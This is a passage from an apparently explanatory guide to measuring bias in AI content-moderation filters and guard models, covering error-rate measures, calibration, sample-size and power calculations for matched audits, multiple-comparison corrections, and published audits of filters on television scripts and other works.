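The difference between two groups' wrongful-flag rates is the easiest measure to convert into a number of books. If the difference is 6 percentage points, the filter wrongly flags six more of every 100 acceptable novels from group A than it would at group B's rate. But a 6-point difference could be between 2% and 8%, a fourfold increase, or between 52% and 58%, a small relative increase for a filter that is already very inaccurate. The ratio of the rates distinguishes these cases, but it can exaggerate differences between small numbers. If a filter wrongly flags three of 500 acceptable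 novels from group A and one of 500 from group B, the ratio is 3, although the counts differ by only two books. An auditor should always publish both groups' rates so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

The odds of a flag are the number of flagged works divided by the number that pass, here 90 to 410 for group A and 60 to 440 for group B. Audits often report odds ratios because logistic regression produces them. Readers tend to mistake them for ratios of rates, which does little harm when flags are rare. With flag rates of 1.8% and 1.2%, the ratio of rates is 1.50 and the odds ratio is 1.51. With flag rates of 60% and 40%, the ratio of rates is still 1.50, but the odds ratio is 2.25.

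If the novels form 500 matched pairs, the auditor can also count the discordant pairs, in which the filter flags one novel and passes the other. Suppose it flags both novels in 40 pairs, only group A's in 50, only group B's in 20, and neither in 390. The difference is still 6 points, since (50 − 20) ÷ 500 = 0.06. The odds ratio for matched pairs is 50 ÷ 20 = 2.5, compared with 1.61 from the unpaired counts. Both ratios are correct, but the paired one describes differences within pairs of similar books, while the other compares the two groups as a whole.

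### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from US hiring, where a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). For a filter, the selection rate is the share of works that pass. If group A's novels pass at 82% and group B's at 88%, the ratio is 0.93 and the filter satisfies the rule, even though it wrongly flags group A's novels 1.5 times as often as group B's.

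The rule is lenient when most works pass and strict when few do. A filter that flags no more than 20% of either group's novels always satisfies it, because both pass rates are then between 80% and 100%. For example, flag rates of 19% and 1% give a pass-rate ratio of 0.82. If a filter flags 90% of one group's documents and 85% of the other's, the pass rates are 10% and 15%, and the ratio of 0.67 fails. The rule therefore makes more sense for a training-data filter that keeps one document in ten than for a chatbot's filter that passes nearly everything.

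The rule was never decisive by itself. Under the same guidelines, a smaller difference can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", so an operator can't prove that a filter is fair just by citing 0.93. A larger difference may not count if it rests on small numbers.

The guidelines are also losing their official standing. Besides the EEOC's planned withdrawal, the federal Office of Personnel Management has removed references to them from its hiring regulations because the Office of Legal Counsel concluded they were unlawful. Auditors can still calculate the ratio, but they have less and less reason to treat 0.8 as a meaningful threshold.

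### Comparing a group with the whole dataset

Proebsting and colleagues use a measure they call speech suppression:

speech suppression = the group's false positive rate ÷ the false positive rate for the whole dataset

A value of 1 means that the filter wrongly flags the group's texts as often as texts in general. The measure is a ratio rather than a difference because a ratio still reveals disparities when the rates are small, and because dividing by the overall rate allows a strict filter to be compared with a lenient one. The measure can also show that a filter over-flags texts about men and texts about women alike, compared with texts that mention neither, which a direct comparison of men with women would miss.

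The drawback is that the group's own texts are part of the whole dataset. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 20% of group A's works and 10% of everyone else's. If w is group A's share of the acceptable works, its speech suppression is

20% ÷ [w × 20% + (1 − w) × 10%]

With equal group sizes, the overall rate is 15%, so the measure is 1.33 for group A, not 2. It would be 1.82 if group A supplied a tenth of the works and 1.05 if it supplied nine tenths. This dilution is mild in Proebsting and colleagues' data, where the largest group, women, accounts for about 13% of the longer texts, but severe in a two-group audit. Dividing one group's value by the other's cancels the overall rate and gives 1.33 ÷ 0.67 = 2.

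Dividing by the overall rate also hides how often a filter is wrong. On the longer texts, which were mostly synopses, texts about men had the highest ratio for both OpenAI's flags (5.05) and Anthropic's moderation prompt for Claude (2.96). OpenAI's filter had the higher ratio but wrongly flagged a smaller share of the texts about men, about 15% compared with about 25% for Anthropic's, because its overall false positive rate was about 3% and Anthropic's was about 8%.

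Checking the two numbers against each other can also expose mistakes. For short comments, the study reports an overall false positive rate of 0.6 for Anthropic's filter and a value of 1.97 for texts about white people. Multiplying them gives 118%, so the two figures cannot describe the same set of texts.

### Medians and moving thresholds

When a service returns scores without flags, Proebsting and colleagues divide the median score of a group's acceptable texts by the median for all acceptable texts. To see what medians can miss, suppose the 18% and 12% in the example come from a threshold of 0.7, and the auditor tries other thresholds on the same scores.

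| Threshold | Group A flagged | Group B flagged | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | 30% | 0 points | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 24% | 20% | 4 points | 1.20 |
| 0.7 | 18% | 12% | 6 points | 1.50 |
| 0.8 | 7% | 6% | 1 point | 1.17 |
| 0.9 | 2% | 3% | −1 point | 0.67 |

In both groups, 70% of the novels score 0.5 or less, so the medians could easily be identical. The gap disappears at a threshold of 0.5 and reverses at 0.9. An auditor who tested several thresholds and published only the most dramatic row would mislead people, and so would an operator who published only the first row.

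In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran toxic-bert, a public toxicity classifier, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The classifier flagged more of the African American English tweets at every threshold except the extremes. Ghimire assumed that every tweet was harmless, so he counted every flag as a false positive. If one set contained more real abuse, part of the gap reflects that difference rather than classifier error.

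He also gives a pair of sentences that differ in one word. "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" scored 0.68, and the version with "Muslim" scored 0.90. A threshold of 0.7 flags only the second. A threshold of 0.6 flags both and one of 0.95 flags neither, so an auditor who looked only at flags would find no bias at either of those settings, despite the 0.22 difference in scores.

### Measures based on ranking

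Borkan and colleagues wanted measures that do not depend on a threshold, so they started from the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen violating text scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. An AUC of 1 means the filter ranks every such pair correctly, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. They calculated it for three combinations of texts, where "others" means texts outside the group.

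| Measure | Violating texts from | Acceptable texts from | A low value points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | The group | The group | Confusion within the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Others | The group | False positives for the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | The group | Others | Misses for the group |

On template sentences, an early version of Perspective API had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 for the word "homosexual" but a BPSN AUC of only 0.43. The classifier was very good at telling hostile sentences about gay people from harmless ones. But the harmless ones usually scored higher than hostile sentences about other people, so no single threshold could work for both groups. After Jigsaw retrained the classifier to reduce the bias, the BPSN AUC rose to 0.91.

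All three measures require violating texts, which audits of published works often lack. A fourth measure, the negative average equality gap, requires only acceptable ones. The auditor compares every acceptable work in the group with every acceptable work outside it, then subtracts 0.5 from the share of comparisons in which the group's work scores higher. The ideal gap is zero and the maximum is 0.5. Suppose group A's three acceptable songs score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, and group B's three score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. Group A's song scores higher in six of the nine comparisons, so its gap is 0.67 − 0.5 = 0.17.

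For "homosexual", this gap fell only from 0.50 to 0.45 between the two versions of Perspective. A harmless sentence with the word still scored higher than one without it about 95% of the time. Retraining had lowered the scores of harmless sentences with the word enough that most hostile sentences scored above them, but it had not made the word neutral. Whether this matters depends on the operator's threshold, and it would matter a great deal with a strict one.

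These measures can also miss differences between groups. Borkan and colleagues simulated a filter whose scores for one group were more spread out but had the same averages, and none of their measures detected the difference. A strict threshold could still flag more of that group's acceptable works. An auditor who knows the operator's threshold should therefore report the error rates at that threshold first and use the ranking measures to show what might happen if the threshold changed.

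### Misses and calibration in guard models

An auditor who ranked filters only by their false positive gaps would put a filter that flags nothing at the top. Proebsting and colleagues deliberately measured only false positives because they wanted to know whose acceptable speech a filter suppresses, and they accept that companies can have good reasons to err on the side of caution. That is a fair question, but an operator can't decide which filter to buy from the answer alone.

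The benchmark *Safety-Flag* (Hu, September 2026) shows how far the two kinds of error can diverge. Hu took about 200 items from each of seven existing safety tests, half harmful and half benign, and gave them to four guard models and six general-purpose language models. The guard model results exclude the test on everyday morality, which guard models aren't meant to assess.

| System | False positive rate | False negative rate | Calibration error |
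|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |
| Average of the general-purpose models | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |

ShieldGemma has the fewest false positives but misses half of the harmful items, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. WildGuard and Aegis each had an advantage on one test that overlapped with their training data. Hu did not break the errors down by group or dialect, so the benchmark provides no evidence about disparate impact. The models are also fairly small and mostly date from 2024.

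The last column concerns calibration. A filter is calibrated if its scores work as probabilities, so that about 70% of the texts scoring 0.7 violate the policy. To measure calibration error, Hu sorted each model's decisions into ten bins by confidence, compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct decisions, and averaged the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. An error of 0.178 means the model's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 18 percentage points on average.

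A filter can be well calibrated without being useful. Among the five general-purpose models that Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error but missed 54% of the harmful items. Hu also reduced the general-purpose models' calibration error to between a third and a sixth of its original size by dividing the log-odds of each score by a constant. This changed none of the models' decisions, so any gap between groups would have stayed the same.

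That holds only when the cut-off is 0.5, as it was in Hu's test. The smallest constant he fitted, 2.7, turns a score of 0.90 into 0.69. An operator who recalibrated a filter but kept a cut-off of 0.7 would start letting that text through, and the auditor would have to measure the gap again.

To choose between filters, Hu combines the two error rates into one cost:

cost = (1 − π) × false positive rate + π × λ × false negative rate

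Here π is the share of texts that are harmful and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false positive. If 5% of texts are harmful and the two errors are equally bad, Llama Guard 3 has a weighted error of 0.063 and WildGuard 0.130. If a miss is ten times worse, WildGuard has the lower weighted error, 0.179 against 0.218. The two filters are equal when λ is about 7. The formula treats everyone's errors alike, so an auditor should calculate the weighted error for each group separately. Even with the filter that has the lowest total, most of the weighted error may fall on one group.

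### Searching for a better threshold

An auditor who adds texts that violate the policy can test whether a different threshold would do less harm. These texts usually have to come from outside the corpus, such as from test sets of hateful posts. They should include texts associated with each group. They should also match the works in the audit as closely as possible in length and form, because a threshold that catches hateful posts may miss the same hatred in a verse.

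Suppose the auditor adds 100 violating texts for each group to the example.

| Threshold | False positive gap | Group A's violations missed | Group B's violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 points | 4 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 4 points | 7 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 6 points | 9 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 1 point | 9 | 9 |
| 0.9 | −1 point | 24 | 22 |

In this example, no violating text scores between 0.7 and 0.8, so raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 adds no misses. It cuts group A's false positive rate from 18% to 7% and group B's from 12% to 6%. An operator therefore can't defend 0.7 as necessary for catching real abuse, and the higher threshold is the kind of alternative considered in the last step of the legal test.

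Real scores will seldom give such a neat result. Moving the threshold to 0.5 would also close the gap and would catch more abuse, but it would wrongly flag 30% of each group's novels, leaving both groups worse off. A threshold that looks best on one set of texts may do so by chance, so the auditor should choose it using half of the texts and check it on the other half.

### Equal error rates against calibration

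Even a well-chosen threshold cannot satisfy every definition of fairness. Critics of COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) addressed this dispute by proving that a score generally cannot meet both standards if the base rate, the share of a group that really belongs in the category, differs between the groups.

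The core of the argument is short. Let p be the share of a group's texts that violate the policy. Suppose acceptable texts have the same average score, x, in both groups, and violating texts have the same average score, y. The group's overall average is then (1 − p)x + py. If the scores are calibrated, that average must also equal p. So

x + p(y − x) = p

has to hold for two different values of p, and it can do so only if x = 0 and y = 1. That is a filter that never makes a mistake. Any other filter has to give up calibration or equal average scores.

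*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) explains why flags that are equally accurate for two groups can still produce different false positive rates when the groups' violation rates differ. Suppose 300 of group A's 1,000 texts violate the policy and 100 of group B's 1,000 do. In each group, the filter catches 80% of the violations and 80% of its flags are correct. It has therefore wrongly flagged 60 of group A's 700 acceptable texts (8.6%) and 20 of group B's 900 (2.2%). If the operator sets both false positive rates to 5% and the filter still catches 80% of the violations, 87% of group A's flags are correct but only 64% of group B's.

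*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proposes a partial solution that requires the scores to be calibrated and the flags to have equal error rates. Applied to COMPAS, this removed the imbalance in errors while keeping the scores calibrated. The arithmetic above still applies, so when error rates are equal but base rates differ, a flag on a text from group B is still more likely to be mistaken.

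Equal error rates are the better standard for an audit of novels or songs. The auditor decides how many violating texts to include and so partly determines the base rates in the corpus. The share of flags that are correct changes with those base rates, but the false positive rate does not.

Base rates differ in the material that filters process in practice. In Borkan and colleagues' collection of 1.8 million online comments, raters labelled 8% of all comments toxic but 28% of those that mentioned gay people. These rates depend on raters' labels, which can be as biased as the labels on tweets. This matters because an operator might cite such figures to defend a higher false positive rate for one group.

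## How many works an audit needs

If an auditor tests 50 novels from each group, a gap of 6 percentage points is a difference of three books. Another 50 novels from each group might have shown no gap, or a gap in the other direction. Larger samples reduce the effect of chance, and before collecting any texts, the auditor can estimate how large the sample has to be.

The number of works an audit needs depends on the desired power, the probability that the audit will find a statistically significant gap if a gap of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80% power at a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap. Many studies have too little power. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated that only 46% of the improvements reported in a set of papers on language models came from tests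 with adequate power.

### McNemar's test

In the earlier example of 500 matched pairs, the filter flagged only group A's novel in 50 pairs and only group B's in 20. The other 430 pairs, in which both novels had the same result, give no information about which group the filter burdens more. McNemar's test, published in 1947, therefore uses only the 70 discordant pairs. If the filter had no tendency either way, each of these would be like a coin toss, and group A's novel would be the flagged one in about 35. The usual version of the test, which Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compare with several alternatives, measures how far the result is from an even split:

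z = (A only − B only) ÷ √(A only + B only)

Here z is 30 ÷ √70 = 3.59. Any value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level, and a filter with no tendency would produce a value at least this extreme about three times in 10,000. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 2.8 to 9.2 percentage points.

The formula for z does not include the total number of pairs. If the same 70 discordant pairs came from 50,000 pairs instead of 500, z would still be 3.59, but the gap would be 0.06 percentage points instead of 6. The auditor therefore has to report the gap as well as the test result.

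### The number of pairs

To plan the audit, the auditor has to guess how often the filter will flag only group A's work and how often it will flag only group B's. The guesses can come from a small pilot or an earlier audit of a similar filter. If d is the share of pairs that are discordant and g is the gap, the number of pairs needed for 80% power at the 5% level is

n = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²)]² ÷ g²

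This is Connor's formula from 1987, as given in *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator*. The manual for the statistics package SAS also describes an older formula by Miettinen, which tends to be slightly more accurate but can underestimate the number of pairs needed.

Suppose the auditor expects the filter to flag only group A's work in 12% of pairs and only group B's in 6%. Then d is 0.18, g is 0.06, and

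n = [0.832 + 0.353]² ÷ 0.0036 ≈ 390 pairs

The auditor would need about four times as many pairs to detect a gap half as large with the same share of discordant pairs. An audit of false positives can count only pairs in which both works are acceptable under the reference label, so the auditor has to collect more than 390 pairs if some will include a work that isn't acceptable.

If the filter also flags both works in 6% of pairs, its overall flag rates are 18% and 12%. An auditor comparing two unmatched groups with these rates would need about 555 works in each group. The advantage of pairing depends on how often the two works in a pair get the same result. The flag rates are 18% and 12% throughout this table.

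| Both flagged | Only A flagged | Only B flagged | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 15.8% | 9.8% | 558 |
| 6% | 12% | 6% | 390 |
| 10% | 8% | 2% | 216 |

In the first row, the filter flags both works in a pair only as often as it would by chance, so pairing does not reduce the required sample. This happens when the auditor matches on features that do not affect flags, such as release year for a filter that flags only swearing. Under the general rule for medical trials in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, pairing multiplies the required sample by 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two results in a pair. In the second row, r is about 0.31.

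Matching can also reduce power because it discards works, for example when an auditor has 555 works per group but can match only 300 of them.

### Several works by one artist

These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. They usually aren't if an artist appears in several pairs. A singer who writes about guns on one song probably does so on others, so the filter's decision on one gives some information about the rest. The design effect is the factor by which this increases the number of pairs needed:

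design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of pairs per artist and r is the correlation between the results of pairs from the same artist. With five pairs per artist and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so an audit that would need 390 independent pairs needs about 860.

| Pairs per artist | Design effect | Pairs needed | Artists needed per group |
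|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 390 | 390 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 507 | 254 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 858 | 172 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 2,613 | 131 |
| 100 | 30.7 | 11,973 | 120 |

With fewer than 117 artists per group, no number of songs would be enough. Werner's rap corpus has 3,911 songs but only 15 artists, so at this correlation it would provide no more information than about 50 independent songs. The same limit applies to chapters of one novel or episodes of one series.

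The table assumes that the auditor first pairs each artist in group A with one in group B, then pairs their songs. If the auditor instead pairs one group B artist's songs with songs by many group A artists, the pairs overlap in more complicated ways and the formula no longer applies.

Tests of language models show how much the correlation can vary. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated standard errors for two reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large on one test but only 1.10 times as large on the other. The required sample grows with the square of the standard error, so the first test would need about nine times as many questions as a calculation ignoring the shared passages would suggest.

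In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew sets of 100 maths problems that a program had generated from templates. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. In a test of programming tasks, the software project behind a task typically explained only about 3% of the variation in results, and about 1% after Qiu removed the effect of task difficulty. Matching songs closely on violence and swearing may likewise reduce the correlation between pairs by the same artist.

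An auditor can estimate r from a pilot, but the estimate is unreliable if the pilot has too few artists. Qiu used six maths questions to predict how much the standard deviation would increase if the problems were concentrated on ten templates, and most of the errors fell between −38% and +20%. With 15 questions, most fell between −11% and +16%. Qiu cautions that a correlation estimated for one model may not hold for another, so an auditor should not assume that two filters share the same r.

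### More prompts, repeats and models

An auditor with 50 pairs of novels might run each novel 20 times under each of three prompts. The results would fill 3,000 rows, one for each pair, prompt and run, but they would still come from only 50 pairs. If results from the same pair have a correlation of 0.9, the design effect is 54.1, and the 3,000 rows provide about as much information as 55 independent pairs.

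Repeated runs reduce only the randomness in the filter's answers. Miller splits the variance of an average score into two parts, and the same split works for flags:

variance = (variation between works + variation between runs ÷ K) ÷ n

Here K is the number of runs per work and n is the number of works. In Miller's example, where the variance between runs is twice the variance between questions, a second run reduces the total variance by a third, and unlimited runs would reduce it by only two thirds. Many filters give nearly the same answer every time, so repeat runs would reduce the variance much less.

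Variation between works adds sampling error only when an audit draws conclusions about works it didn't test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a system's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A school district that runs a filter over every book it owns has no sampling error if it only wants to know what the filter does to those books. It only needs to repeat the test enough times to average out the randomness in the filter's answers, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains for tests of language models. If the district wants to predict how the filter will treat next year's purchases, the number of books tested also matters.

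An auditor studying one filter learns nothing more about it by testing five others. But if the auditor wants to make a claim about guard models in general, the models are a sample too, and three is a small sample no matter how many novels the auditor tests them on.

The choice of model also matters when a language model supplies the reference labels. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models judge whether 141 chatbot responses were safe. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated safety rate, and their disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding two more prompts and running everything eight times would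 cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) similarly notes that collecting more items cannot remove the error that comes from disagreement between judges.

### Analysing repeated and clustered results

The simplest way to handle repeats is to calculate the share of runs in which the filter flagged each work, then subtract one share from the other within each pair. This leaves one number per pair. If artists supply several pairs, the auditor can use a cluster bootstrap. A program draws artists at random with replacement until it has as many as the original audit, keeps all of each artist's pairs, and recalculates the gap. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps form a confidence interval. If the auditor matched artists in couples, the program should draw whole couples. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in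 Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions instead of their individual paraphrases.

The bootstrap is unreliable with few artists. In Qiu's tests, 95% intervals from resampling whole templates contained the right answer 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. With programming tasks from only two software projects, the figure was 53%. Qiu got much better results by multiplying the width of an ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, using a correlation estimated from other data. An auditor with ten authors could use this method if an earlier audit of the same filter had covered many more authors.

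A mixed model can handle several kinds of clustering at once:

log-odds of a flag = a + b × group + pair + artist + prompt

The last three terms are random effects, which let some pairs, artists and prompts have higher flag rates than others. The standard error of the estimate of b then accounts for this variation. NIST found that such models often give more precise estimates than simple averages, but they require more assumptions. An auditor should convert b into percentage points and check that the bootstrap gives a similar result.

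Most standard methods work poorly on small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that the usual confidence intervals, which rely on a normal approximation, were too narrow, even with the standard adjustment for clusters. Of the methods they tried on clustered data, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

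### Rare flags

If a filter flags very little, almost every pair is concordant. Suppose it flags only group A's work in 1.2% of pairs and only group B's in 0.6%. The ratio is still two to one, but the audit now needs about 3,900 pairs.

The usual version of McNemar's test is also less reliable with few discordant pairs. The exact version calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly. If there are five discordant pairs and all go against group A, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, so the exact test needs at least six discordant pairs to reach significance at the 0.05 level. Fagerland and colleagues found that the exact test is too cautious. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. For the same five pairs, the mid-p value is 0.031.

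Across 9,595 combinations of sample size and probabilities, the mid-p test's false alarm rate never exceeded the 5% limit. The exact test's rate never rose above 3.7%, so it gave up power for no benefit. In one medical example, 16 patients changed in one direction and 6 in the other, which gave an exact p-value of 0.053 and a mid-p value of 0.035. An auditor should choose between the two tests before seeing the results, to avoid picking whichever gives the preferred answer.

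A filter that flags none of 100 novels may still have a false positive rate above zero. Bowyer and colleagues point out that the usual confidence interval has zero width in this case. The 95% Wilson interval, one of the methods they recommend, runs from 0% to 3.7%.

Scores can reveal a difference that flags are too rare to show. If group A's works score 0.03 higher on average than their partners, and the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.2, about 350 pairs are enough to detect the gap. The auditor can report the gap as evidence of different treatment, but not as a difference in wrongful flags.

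Some groups are too small for any test to be useful. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a small group's results must be before a test can show bias. For example, suppose a filter wrongly flags 10% of acceptable films overall and an auditor has 18 acceptable films about one religion. A test at the 5% significance level would find over-flagging only if the filter flagged at least five of the 18. If the filter's true error rate for films about that religion were 20%, twice the overall rate, the test would detect this only about 28% of the time.

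### Many groups and categories

An audit of nine groups and five filters involves 45 comparisons. Even if no filter treated any group differently, 45 independent tests would have a 90% chance of producing at least one significant result at the 5% level. Testing each category of harm or each prompt separately multiplies the number of comparisons. Yu and colleagues' 17 questions and six models allow 102 comparisons of challenged and unchallenged books.

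Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. The auditor lists the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%. It counts as significant every p-value up to the last one that is below its cut-off. The example below applies both methods to five invented groups.

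| Group | p-value | Holm cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| Muslims | 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| Gay people | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.03 |
| Disabled people | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| Older people | 0.400 | 0.050 | 0.05 |

Four gaps are significant without a correction for multiple comparisons. All four remain significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, but only two do under Holm's method, which is stricter. Benjamini–Hochberg is suitable for deciding which groups to study further. An auditor should use Holm's method before publicly accusing a company of bias against a particular group.

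The correction for multiple comparisons has to include every comparison the auditor made, not just those reported. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) re-examined a ranking of nine language models on a 14,042-question test. After correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including one of 1.3 percentage points. Chandrahas had to treat the scores as unpaired because the individual answers were unavailable, and a paired test might have found more of the gaps significant.

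Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of works an audit needs. With ten comparisons, each tested at a significance level of 0.5%, the main example needs about 660 pairs per comparison instead of 390. An auditor can limit this increase by naming one main comparison in advance, such as one filter's false positive rates for Black and white novelists, and testing it at the full 5% level. The auditor then corrects the other comparisons as a separate set and describes them as exploratory.

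An auditor who runs the same works through several filters can also test whether the filters differ. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of five language models on 100 questions about orthodontics, started with Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to more than two systems. Where relevant, it then compared pairs of models using McNemar's test with Holm's correction.

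### Simulating a complicated audit

No simple formula covers an audit with unequal numbers of songs per artist, three prompts and a filter whose decisions can vary between runs. Card and colleagues recommend simulation. The auditor writes a program that simulates the results of an audit of a given size. It gives each artist a tendency to attract flags, adds the assumed gap between groups, and generates a result for every song, prompt and run. The program then applies the planned test. The power is the share of several thousand simulated audits in which the test finds a significant difference in the right direction.

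The auditor can change the number of artists until the power reaches 80%, and should repeat this with less favourable assumptions, such as a smaller gap or a higher correlation within artists. Running the simulation with no gap is also a useful check. If more than about 5% of these simulated audits show a significant gap, the planned analysis is probably ignoring some of the clustering.

The auditor has to set the sample size before the main run. If the auditor instead keeps adding works and retesting, the result will eventually reach significance even if the filter treats the groups identically.

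### Why small audits exaggerate the gap

Suppose the true rates are 12% and 6%, as before, but the auditor has only 100 pairs. The power is then about 30%. With the expected 18 discordant pairs, the result is significant only if the filter flags group A's work in at least 14 of them, a gap of 10 percentage points. The true gap is 6 points, so an audit of this size can find a significant difference only by overestimating it. Its significant results would average nearly 11 points, compared with just under 7 for an audit of 390 pairs.

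Card and colleagues give a similar example, in which two classifiers disagree on 10% of items: one is correct on 6% of all items and the other on the remaining 4%. A test with 500 items has a power of about 25%, and its significant results exaggerate the difference by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, the power is nearly 80% and the average exaggeration falls to a factor of 1.1. Significant results from tests with low power are also more likely to point in the wrong direction.

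If ten teams each audit a filter with 100 pairs and only those with significant results publish, the published gaps will be nearly twice the real one. A larger audit that later finds a 6-point gap might look like evidence that the filter has improved.

### Reporting no difference

Small audits can also make a filter look fair. Suppose an auditor tests 100 pairs, and the filter flags only group A's work in nine and only group B's in six. The difference is not statistically significant (p is about 0.44), but its 95% confidence interval runs from −4.6 to 10.6 percentage points. The filter might slightly favour group A, or it might wrongly flag about ten more of every 100 books by group A than by group B. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls reporting such results as "no difference" one of the most widespread errors in the scientific literature.

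The auditor should state the smallest gap that the audit had an 80% chance of detecting. The table assumes that 18% of pairs are discordant.

| Pairs | Smallest detectable gap, independent pairs | With a design effect of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.7 points | 17.2 points |
| 200 | 8.4 points | 12.3 points |
| 390 | 6.0 points | 8.9 points |
| 1,000 | 3.8 points | 5.6 points |
| 5,000 | 1.7 points | 2.5 points |

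The number of works should be based on assumptions made before the audit. Card and colleagues advise against calculating statistical power from the gap the audit found, because the result only restates the p-value.

To support a claim that a filter treats two groups alike, the auditor needs an equivalence test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual method, two one-sided tests. The auditor first decides on the smallest gap that would matter, say 3 percentage points in either direction. One test checks whether the data rule out a gap of 3 points or more against group A, and the other does the same for group B. If both succeed at the 5% level, the auditor can conclude that any gap is smaller than 3 points. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −3 and 3 points.

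Suppose an audit of 2,000 independent pairs finds 190 in which the filter flagged only group A's work and 170 in which it flagged only group B's. The gap is 1 point, with a 90% interval from −0.6 to 2.6. The filter passes because the interval rules out a 3-point gap. The audit of 100 pairs would fail by a wide margin. An operator could improve the odds of a favourable result on an ordinary significance test by commissioning a small audit, but that would make an equivalence test harder to pass. Even if the filter treats both groups identically, an auditor needs about 1,700 pairs for an 80% chance of ruling out a 3-point gap.

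The auditor has to set the limit before seeing the data and justify it by how many books or songs could be wrongly rejected. If a training-data filter screens a million acceptable documents from each group, a gap just under 3 percentage points could mean nearly 30,000 more wrongly rejected documents from one group. A very large audit can also find a statistically significant gap within the limit, which means the filter does flag one group's work more often, but by less than the auditor decided would matter. For example, if the filter flags only group A's work in 1,000 of 10,000 pairs and only group B's in 900, the gap is 1 percentage point and the p-value is about 0.02.

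## What audits of television, films, books and lyrics have found

Few audits have tested filters on published works. Two cover television and film, and one covers books. The nearest equivalent for songs is a study of how training-data filters treat hip-hop lyrics. None of the four compared individually matched works, so the gaps they report could come from differences between the works as well as from the filters.

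### Television scripts in 2023

Mahomed and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT's filter would let people write the kind of television that millions already watch. They collected synopses of 1,392 episodes from the first seasons of 100 popular shows and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 turn them into scripts. They then ran OpenAI's moderation endpoint on these scripts and one real script from each of 81 shows.

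| Scripts | Number | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 81 | 69.1% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 6,618 | 18.6% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 3,309 | 17.2% |

The endpoint flagged half of the real scripts rated TV-PG and 71% of those rated TV-14, although OpenAI accepted users aged 13 and over. With only 81 scripts, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate runs from 58% to 78%. These results apply to a version of the endpoint that OpenAI soon replaced.

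Real scripts were about 20 times as long as generated ones, and length alone could explain the whole gap in how often they were flagged. GPT-3.5's scripts were flagged 18.6% of the time. If every 576-word stretch of a real script had that same chance of being flagged, independently of the rest, about 98% of real scripts would contain at least one flagged stretch.

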